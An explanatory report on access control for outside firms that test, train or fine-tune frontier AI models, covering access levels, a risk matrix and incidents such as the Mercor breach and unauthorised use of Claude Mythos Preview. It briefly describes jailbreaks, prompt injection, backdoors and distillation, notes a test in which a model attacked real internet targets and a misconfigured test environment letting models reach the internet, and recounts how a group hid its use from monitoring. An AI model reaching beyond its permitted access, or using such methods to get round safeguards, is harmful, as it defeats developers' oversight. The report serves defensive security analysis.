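# Security and access controls for contractors and fine-tuning firms that hold access to frontier AI models

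## The outside firms and the access they hold

The companies that train the most capable AI models depend on outsiders for much of the work. They buy training examples from other firms, let specialists test models before release, and sell access to businesses that build products on them. Each of these deals gives people the company does not employ access to part of a valuable and occasionally dangerous system. Many of the outside firms also serve several clients at once, some of which are rivals. Security and access control for these firms means deciding who inside them can reach which models, data and findings, and being able to check afterwards that no one exceeded those limits.

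### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, usually trained with an enormous amount of computing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon among that month's releases. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model. A contractor is any outside firm or person with access to the model for a client's work. The client can be the developer or another organisation that uses the developer's model, such as a bank or ministry.

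Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models private and let others send queries through an interface. Such models are called "closed". An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter.

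Developers use safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help: training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring who asks for what. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken it, on purpose or by accident.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower job. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies a file of example inputs, each with the output it wants, and the training software adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble the examples. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten but warns that so few will hardly change anything. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model makes many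 attempts, the rule grades each one, and the software shifts the weights towards those that scored well. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes this process. Both methods use the customer's material to shape the tuned model, so a mix-up between two customers can involve the model as well as the files.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing, as Google Cloud notes, and the usual shortcut is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. Microsoft uses a kind called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model holds its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers, less than one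 per cent of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. One base model can then serve many customers, each with its own adapter.

### Four kinds of contractor

Data and feedback suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Scale find and pay people to write example answers, grade a model's attempts and correct its mistakes. The developer trains the model on the results. Developers use these suppliers because they need judgement from many people in many fields but have little reason to employ them all permanently. A supplier may never have access to the model, but it knows something about what the developer is trying to teach the model, which would interest a competitor.

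Fine-tuning firms adapt an existing model to a client's task. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets clients turn open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into custom models that they own. The client writes the training procedure and Together runs the machines; other firms write the procedure as well. Clients pay for fine-tuning when prompting a standard model is no longer enough. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. A model that could look up the documentation had an 11 per cent pass rate on the company's coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools reached around 60 per cent, but took about two minutes per response.

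Evaluators test a model's abilities, such as whether it can help with a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards withstand determined attempts to get round them. According to Hurel and colleagues, Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks by itself, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Developers have their own evaluation teams, which can see more of the system, but they bring in outsiders to confirm internal results, try other methods and add staff, and because a company under commercial pressure may have blind spots. Outsiders' access can be brief. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*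 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Mint's *AI slowdown?* summarised a post in which Anthropic said that METR and another firm, Frontier Design, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

Other firms build products on a developer's models. Microsoft reports that DraftWise, a legal technology start-up, fine-tuned OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud with proprietary legal data so that lawyers could use them to draft and review contracts. Three companies were therefore involved before any lawyer used the tuned models. OpenAI trained the base models, Microsoft runs them, and DraftWise supplied the data.

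The categories overlap. A firm that builds test questions for one developer can also sell training examples to a second and tune a model for a bank.

### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Very little of this tuning touches the newest closed models. OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning business. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, restricted it on July 2 to organisations that had run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. For tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, that date was October 23. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, found four OpenAI models open to tuning. Of those, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1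 mini remain.

Microsoft has kept fine-tuning available longer. Its May 2026 list of supported models covered GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, all well behind the frontier. By June it also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only by invitation.

Among the large closed developers, Google offers the most recent models for fine-tuning. In August 2026, customers could apply reinforcement fine-tuning to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Google's instructions for supervised tuning used 3.5 Flash as their example. Those lists of supported models predate the Gemini 4 family, and Flash is Google's lighter line.

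Anthropic's offer is the narrowest. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company had already withdrawn the model from its own interface on April 20, but Amazon sets its own retirement dates on Bedrock, its platform for renting models. The same Amazon list has seven of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta also published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, so a customer could tune that model without asking anyone. The Future of Life Institute recorded no tuning service for xAI, only the released weights of the old Grok 1.

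An ordinary customer of a closed frontier model can therefore do little more than send it queries, while evaluators and invited partners get deeper access. Firms that want to change a model thoroughly turn to open-weight models. In 2024, Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* carried a statement from Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and accountants, that it was looking forward to tuning the model. But Lorica reports that light tuning of commercial models improved the tasks the company cared about and damaged other abilities. Its team now starts from a strong open-weight model and trains it at length on company data. The model's developer does not control access to that copy of the weights, so the firm that holds it is solely responsible for securing it.

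### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, which Hurel and colleagues adopted in the RUSI paper. The levels' names come from engineering, where a tester of a "black box" sees only its inputs and outputs.

| Access level | What the contractor can see | What the contractor can change |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Final answers, refusals, basic documentation | Nothing inside the model |
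| AL2 (grey-box) | Also the probabilities behind each word, the model's raw reasoning text, selected internal activity, system prompts (the standing instructions a model runs under) and evaluation results | The model's behaviour, by fine-tuning on the contractor's own data; sampling settings |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also the weights, the full architecture, the training data and the developer's threat models | Everything, including the weights and the safety controls |

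Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, whereas the RUSI paper places it at AL2. AL2 seems to fit better when the tuning happens on a developer's or cloud company's platform, because the customer changes how the model behaves and can query it but doesn't receive a copy of the base weights.

Both papers deal with access for evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues cover only closed models. The access levels fit other contractors less well. A bank that tunes Gemini through Google's console has one AL2 right, the right to change the model's behaviour, but sees little more than an AL1 user does. A data supplier may have no access to the model but still hold some of its training data, which the RUSI paper gives evaluators only at AL3. Anyone who sorts contractors by access level alone would therefore approve the data supplier with little or no scrutiny.

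Nor does the level measure danger. Charnock and colleagues include under black-box access the case of an evaluator who queries a version that does not refuse, and a contractor at AL1 with such a reduced-safeguard model can get help that an ordinary AL2 customer cannot. (Hurel and colleagues rate the risks separately, for each kind of access.)

Holding everyone at AL1 would be simple, but testing would suffer. Testers limited to queries can miss a dangerous ability that deeper access would reveal, and they can misjudge why a model behaved as it did. The word probabilities available at AL2 make measurements steadier, but they may also let an evaluator work out the model's size and parts of its design, which developers treat as trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections can probably contain such risks, but concede that these protections take staff time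 and experience that developers may not have to spare.

### Two ways of serving several clients

A contractor can work for several rival developers. An evaluator might test one company's unreleased model in March and a competitor's in April, and could learn each developer's secrets, including what the model can do, where it fails and how the company trained it. Those secrets can spread without anyone copying a file. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with several AI companies as clients could carry tacit knowledge between them, which is know-how that people absorb without writing it down and may not notice they are using.

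Alternatively, a contractor can adapt a single developer's model for several customers. The developer may see no conflict, because none of its rivals is involved and every customer pays to use its model. The secrets belong to the customers and sit in training files, adapters and logs. Many customers can be involved. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, mentions "hundreds of customers" running tuned versions of those two models. Software can keep much of the customers' data separate if somebody sets it up correctly, but it is much less help with what an evaluator remembers.

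Small firms may well do both testing and fine-tuning. Suppose a fictional firm has 12 staff and five clients. It tests unreleased models for two rival developers, A and B. With A's permission, it also fine-tunes one of A's models for each of two rival banks, P and Q, using that bank's own records. The fifth client, defence ministry M, wants to know what a model can do with some of its safeguards off. If nobody worked for more than one client, each client would get two or three people, with no one left to run the office or cover for a sick colleague. Both banks will ask for the engineer who knows most about fine-tuning. A is a client on one contract and supplies the model on two others, so the people who find a flaw in A's next model sit a few desks from the people tuning its current one for the banks.

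The firm has to keep its clients apart, so that what it learns from one does not reach another and one client's records do not end up in another's model. It also has to protect the dangerous capabilities it works with, and any it discovers during testing, from thieves and from its own staff. Its clients cannot see inside the firm or read one another's contracts, so they need a way to check that it does both.

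## How a contractor's access is lost or misused

Outsiders' access to a model can be misused or exposed with or without an attacker. A thief may steal a login, an employee may misuse their own, or a project manager may leave a folder open to the public. Hurel and colleagues sort the possibilities into seven risks and add an eighth heading, weaponisation, for the harm that can follow. They wrote the list for evaluators, but most of it also applies to data suppliers and fine-tuning firms.

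### Seven risks and what they can lead to

Model theft gives an outsider a working copy of the model. The thief can copy the weights directly or use distillation, which is slower but requires only the ability to send queries. In distillation, the thief asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on its answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI complained about abuse of its ordinary query interface and did not allege a break-in.

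A rival can also rebuild a model without a copy if it learns enough about how the developer built it, including the training methods and data. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the computer systems Google uses to train its AI. Hurel and colleagues could not tell whether the alleged theft had helped anyone rebuild a model.

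Model manipulation changes the model itself, for example by slipping harmful examples into its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain input. A safety bypass works through the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. A user may word a request to get around the model's safety training (a jailbreak), or an attacker may hide instructions in an email or document that the model processes for someone else (prompt injection). A jailbreak's effect ends with the session, while manipulation affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

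A model can be exposed by accident, without an attacker. In February 2023, Meta gave an early model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once people had downloaded the files, Meta could not take them back.

The last two risks concern the contractor's right to log in. In credential compromise, an attacker gets a password, key or access token, perhaps through a fake login page or with help from an insider. In access persistence, an account still works after the agreed period has ended.

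Weaponisation is the use of a model to cause harm, and it can start from legitimate access. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure that a criminal had used Claude to automate reconnaissance, password theft and break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

The paper acknowledges that few of its examples involve a contractor. Its example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose creator claimed to have trained an open-weight model further on data about malware. Nobody had to abuse any access to make it. The examples show that each kind of harm happens somewhere, but they are a poor guide to how often it reaches developers through outside firms.

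### How the matrix rates each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues then rate each combination of a risk and a kind of access that an evaluator might hold. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes a little or indirectly. A dash marks a combination they consider not applicable.

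| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals ("write" access) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
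| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Servers and other computing equipment | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

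Write access has four high ratings, twice as many as any other row. Someone with write access can alter the model's behaviour directly, such as by removing a safeguard or adding a backdoor, while someone who can only read the model's internals has to find a weakness and then exploit it. The change remains after the person logs out, and if their write access stays open, they can come back and make more. Theft gets only a medium rating in this row because a thief needs to read the weights, not change them.

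However, this row covers very different customers, from those who fine-tune at AL2 to those with full control of the weights at AL3. A bank that tunes Gemini on Google's platform may produce an adapter with weakened safeguards, but it doesn't change the base model that other customers use. An evaluator who can edit the shared weights could affect every user. The high ratings fit the evaluator better than the bank, unless the bank's tuned model gives dangerous help.

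The relevant row for a data supplier is training data, which is rated high for capability reconstruction and accidental exposure. Evaluation results are also rated high for accidental exposure, because a report on where a model's safeguards fail would help anyone trying to get past them.

The paper describes query access and evaluation results as the kinds with the lowest overall risk, but its table suggests otherwise, because configuration is the only row without a high rating. The table also has a dash under persistence for access to weights, although an account that can still read them months after a test has ended is surely a persistence risk. The dash under credentials for connected tools is hard to explain too, because the paper elsewhere lists access tokens among the things an evaluator of those tools may hold. The table works better as a checklist than as a score to add up. Its ratings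 describe only how much a kind of access helps an attacker, so a firm still has to judge how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

The ratings come from expert judgement. RUSI gathered input from 39 experts through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The experts included staff of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Participants and other specialists reviewed the drafts. Google, which decides how much access evaluators get to its own models, supported the project. The paper argues against blanket restrictions, so it shows no obvious bias towards keeping evaluators out.

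Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them as developers and evaluators collect data on actual incidents. Some of the threats are still hypothetical. The ratings do not cover firms that label data or tune models for banks, so applying the table to them is extrapolation.

### Stolen logins and accounts left open

Credential compromise has a medium rating in six of the matrix's eight rows, but Hurel and colleagues also call it a cross-cutting risk because it amplifies the others. A thief with a stolen login can do whatever its owner could. Query access is enough to try to get round the safeguards or collect answers for distillation, and permission to download weights lets the thief take the model. The thief also looks like a legitimate user, so the developer may see nothing unusual.

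An account left open after the work ends gives a thief more time to use it. Suppose an engineer at the fictional 12-person firm tests developer A's unreleased model for two weeks in March, and A forgets to close the account until the end of August. The account is open for about 26 weeks, 13 times as long as the work required. The engineer would probably have noticed a strange login during the test, but by June nobody is checking the account. Even with a modest daily query limit, a patient thief could use the extra months to collect far more answers than the test needed.

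Attackers can also use one stolen credential to steal others. In August 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group reported that attackers had stolen tokens from Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft that other companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records. According to Salesloft, they were mainly looking for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. A company could therefore lose its cloud keys through a chatbot that was not connected to its cloud account.

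### The breach at Mercor

Attackers also broke into Mercor, a data supplier that works with several leading developers. Mercor used LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. According to the security firm Halborn, malware inserted into LiteLLM's code gave the attacker credentials for Mercor's systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the tampering to a group known as TeamPCP and the break-in to another group, Lapsus$, which had targeted Mercor.

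Checking new versions of outside software before installing them, or keeping important credentials off the machines that ran LiteLLM, could have stopped the attack at this step. But malware can pass such checks, and a small firm that depends on hundreds of open-source components cannot study them all. It is more realistic to assume that one of them will eventually contain malware and to limit what it can reach.

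According to a summary by the security vendor Halborn, an intruder at Mercor moved through various internal systems and took an estimated 4 terabytes of data, including messages, source code, database records and videos of contractors. Halborn says the data also included passport scans and Social Security numbers, as well as detailed records of how OpenAI chooses training data, how Meta builds its reinforcement learning and how Anthropic applies safety labels to its models' output. If the summary is right, the intruder took the kind of material that gives training data its high rating for capability reconstruction.

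Separate credentials for each client's records would have limited the loss, since each set would have opened only one client's files. An alarm on bulk transfers might also have helped, because copying 4 terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about nine hours, long enough for somebody to notice and cut the connection. If Mercor had deleted passport scans after verifying people's identities, there would have been fewer to steal.

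Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, and Tom's Hardware reports that other clients were reconsidering theirs. A pause stops a client from handing over more material, but it doesn't recover the files the intruder already has. Halborn reports that the stolen details included Anthropic's naming conventions for its tools. Several class actions accuse Mercor of exposing people's personal information.

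### Unauthorised users reach Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. It offered Mythos to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies, along with about 40 more organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would normally take human professionals days. Mythos completed it in several of its attempts, according to Jungco (2026) in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

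Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documentation and one anonymous source familiar with the matter. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where people hunt for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's report that the group guessed where Mythos was located online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that the Mercor breach had revealed details of that format.

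Anthropic could have made its models' addresses harder to guess by changing its naming format once it knew of the breach, or by giving new models random addresses. Neither would be enough by itself, because everyone who uses a model legitimately has to know its address, and the address tends to get out sooner or later. A model should therefore stay secure even if a stranger learns its address.

A correct guess would have been useless without permission to enter. According to Slashdot's extracts, the source had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and through it had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for testing them. The extracts do not explain why that permission also gave access to Mythos. The obvious control is to approve each account for named models and have the server check that list at every request. An evaluator with permission to test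 one model would then get an error message when trying to use another, even after guessing correctly.

An expiry date might also have helped if the person's evaluation work had finished, because the access should have ended with it. That would make this a case of access persistence. If the person was still working for the evaluator, the account was properly open, and only the check on individual models would have stopped the group.

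Press accounts describe this step differently. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group used the "credentials" of a member who worked for a contractor, while Bloomberg wrote of the person's "access". Tom's Hardware says the worker opened the model to colleagues, while Bloomberg described members of a forum. The remedy depends on whether the access was stolen or shared. A physical security key can stop a thief who has copied a password, but not someone who has the key and lets friends in on purpose. Restricting the account to a computer that the contractor manages would make sharing more awkward, but a willing insider could still type in friends' questions.

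After gaining access, the group tried tasks such as building simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity, hoping that Anthropic would not notice. A filter for dangerous requests would not have flagged a request for a website. Anthropic could have caught the group by checking who was using the model instead of what they were asking, since any request from an account outside the approved organisations should have raised an alarm. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group had been doing this for 14 days when the story appeared. It still had access at that point, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

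### What Anthropic confirmed

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not confirm that the access Bloomberg reported had taken place. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. VKTR, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had since shut the group out, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic later published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in response to a different set of incidents, including one in which a misconfigured third-party test environment let its models reach the internet.

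The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. The rest of the account depends much more on the source's word. As a member of the group, the source has an obvious reason to describe its intentions as harmless, and a demonstration in April does not show what anyone typed two weeks earlier. The source also claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the failure was much broader than one badly protected address.

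Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that had given the person access, for security reasons, and none of these accounts identifies the vendor environment as Mercor's. Tom's Hardware writes that Anthropic was breached because of the breach at Mercor, which goes further than Bloomberg did. In Bloomberg's version, Mercor's data helped the group to find the model, and a contractor's permission let it in. The two may well have come from different firms. The matrix would not have warned Anthropic of this, because it rates each kind of access separately. A leaked naming format looks minor when the question is what Mercor might lose, and ordinary testing access looks acceptable when the question is what the evaluator might do. (Hurel and colleagues do warn that low-risk access can open the way to something worse.)

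Some security professionals thought a leak was bound to happen. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the invited companies had probably been able to use Mythos. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. If each of n people independently has a probability p of leaking access, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is one in a thousand. With 50 people the chance is about 5 per cent, and with 2,000 it is about 86 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but choosing companies carefully gives limited protection if each company then gives access to hundreds of its staff.

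Lindner's count also leaves out the person who apparently let the group in, who worked for an evaluator rather than one of the invited companies. A developer that wants to know how many people can reach a restricted model has to include its contractors' staff, then check the count against the access its servers actually allow. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. The group's success shows only that a capable state might have found the same route.

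Ram Varadarajan, who runs Acalvio, a company that sells security products, told SiliconANGLE that the access "didn't require a sophisticated attack". He blamed developers for treating access control as a policy instead of building it into their systems. He has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it fits what Bloomberg described. The contractor was presumably not supposed to open Mythos, but no working technical check enforced that rule.

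The damage could have been much worse. The press accounts describe a group that sent queries to Mythos, and none mentions copied weights. Anthropic could end that kind of misuse by closing the account. It could not have revoked access to stolen weights, as Meta found with LLaMA.

### The folder that Surge left open

A contractor can also expose a developer's information without being attacked. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Surge AI, a data supplier to Anthropic, had left a folder open to the public. (The RUSI paper gives the date as July 2024, but the article it cites appeared on July 23, 2025.) The folder contained guidance on which websites gig workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary of the report, there was no evidence that anyone had used the contents maliciously.

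They list the case under access persistence because an attacker who found such a folder could have kept coming back to it. It seems to fit better under accidental exposure, since no one had granted access that then outlasted its purpose. The contents were far less dangerous than a model's weights, but they would have interested a competitor, because a list of preferred websites partly reveals which sources Anthropic trusted and wanted its models to learn from.

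Surge could have blocked public links by default, a simple setting that file-sharing services usually offer, so that employees had to ask before making a folder public. A firm can also check regularly which of its files outsiders can open, and a client can run the same check on folders that hold its material. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the folder could be opened without one.

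## Conflicts between clients served at the same time

A contractor that works for several clients at once can harm them even if it keeps every intruder out. What it learns about one developer may help another. A client's rival may buy the firm. The firm may have to test a model it helped train, or it may sell one client material it made for another.

### What a contractor learns from its work

Developers have to share a lot of information with their suppliers. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), customers of the data supplier Scale AI often gave it proprietary data and prototypes of the products its workers were helping to improve. Even an order for data can reveal a developer's plans. If developer A asks for several thousand worked problems in tax law, the supplier can guess that A wants its next model to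 handle tax work, and can guess roughly when A will release it from the deadline.

A change in a developer's data orders can reveal a change in its strategy. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, wrote that OpenAI had shifted towards models that imitate human reasoning or carry out tasks with little supervision, and wanted more specialised data for them. A supplier would probably notice such a shift before the public saw a product. Reuters reported that a single expert annotation can cost up to $100, so the subjects for which a developer pays that much closely match its priorities.

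Knowing about a client's failures can also help its rivals. Suppose an engineer at the fictional 12-person firm learns in March, while testing A's model, that A spent three months on a training method and then dropped it. In April, rival developer B mentions that it is about to try the same method. The engineer could save B three months just by looking doubtful. Nobody has copied a file, so the leak doesn't appear in any log, and the engineer may not remember where the doubt came from. Charnock and colleagues worry about this kind of tacit knowledge.

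It is hard to say how often this happens. Reuters reported that Scale's customers feared exposure, but it did not report a leak. Developers also learn about one another from job advertisements, published research and staff hired from each other. Much of the information loses its value quickly. Once A has released its model, B can test how well it handles tax law. The abandoned method stays secret for longer, because the released model does not reveal it.

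A developer can protect itself by telling the contractor less, but the work may suffer. Omer Nevo, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular, told the Israeli business newspaper Globes that his firm could not see some of the instructions Anthropic gave a model before a test in which the model attacked real targets on the internet. Nevo thinks those instructions contributed to the accident. He has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but a tester who does not know a model's instructions will find it harder to predict what the model will do.

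### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose customers included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on what it calls superintelligence. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board and told employees he would take a few of them with him, according to Fortune (2025). Scale knew a lot about the plans of several developers, and one of them, Meta, was now its largest outside investor and employed its former chief executive.

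Google, Scale's largest customer, reacted within days. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it planned to leave. One of them said Google had meant to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. Google had spent some $150 million in 2024, about 17 per cent of Scale's revenue of $870 million. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was pulling back from Scale and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was looking to leave.

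OpenAI is a less clear case. Its finance chief said just after the deal that it would keep working with Scale, but days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing out the work. The spokesperson told Metz that the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment, because Scale lacked the expertise OpenAI needed. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had started pulling back several months earlier. It is therefore an overstatement to list OpenAI among the clients that left because of Meta's investment, although the deal is unlikely to have encouraged it to stay.

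Scale tried to reassure its other customers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised on Scale's behalf that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They wrote that Scale kept each customer's data isolated and that Wang would have no part in daily management. Scale's conflict rules included recusal, which keeps directors out of discussions in which they have a competing interest. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had "no preferential access".

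These promises cover files and future decisions, but they do much less about what Wang and the departing employees already knew. Wang had run the company until that week, so he presumably knew roughly what its biggest customers were buying. As a director he still had a duty to keep Scale's secrets, but a customer would struggle to prove that something he remembered had influenced a decision at Meta. Lennon and Levinson also cited security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors grant these based on how a company protects its data in general, not on whether a part-owner can learn a rival's plans.

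None of these reports says that Meta obtained a rival's information. Google's decision to leave Scale makes sense even if Meta never did. Two of Reuters' sources said that data-labelling contracts let a customer leave quickly, and other suppliers were eager for the work, so leaving was fairly easy. If Google had stayed and Scale had leaked Google's plans, Google might never have found out.

Jonathan Siddharth, who runs Scale's competitor Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was now essential, and the head of Handshake, another supplier, said that demand for its services had tripled overnight. Both statements also promoted the speakers' own companies. A supplier with a neutral owner can still be insecure. Mercor, which Metz named as one of the firms OpenAI had come to rely on instead, was later breached.

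Scale survived by serving other kinds of client. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that it cut 14 per cent of its staff about a month after the deal and, in 2026, cut dozens more jobs in the team that supplies frontier developers. By then it had signed contracts with the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and the law firm Simpson Thacher, and Forbes expected its revenue to pass $1 billion that year. Droege had already told Axios of a turn towards applications and government work (*Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). A hospital does not compete with Meta to train models, so it has much less to fear from Meta's stake than Google had.

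### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

A rival can also buy a developer's customer. OpenAI had supplied models for nearly four years to Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several companies. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so a company that trains a competing model, Grok, now owned a product that handled many of OpenAI's answers.

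OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would give it no new models in the meantime. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change in who owned or ran Cursor, and the 76 days' notice was the longest it provided for. OpenAI had no complaint about Cursor's own conduct and praised its team. It objected to the new owner, writing that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

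Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, a practice called distillation. That gave OpenAI a concrete reason to worry about Cursor, since whoever runs such a tool may be able to collect the answers it delivers. The planned cutoff would not have fully prevented this. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys, and the answers would presumably still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned.

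OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells its own programming tool, Codex. The market-research firm IDC (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic.

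Anthropic kept its models in Cursor despite the same change of owner. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of SpaceX either, because it reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, a figure that Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* takes from TechCrunch.

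OpenAI extended Cursor's access past November 12 without setting a new cutoff date, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had been especially concerned about in August. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams and said the deal put stronger protections around its models and their outputs.

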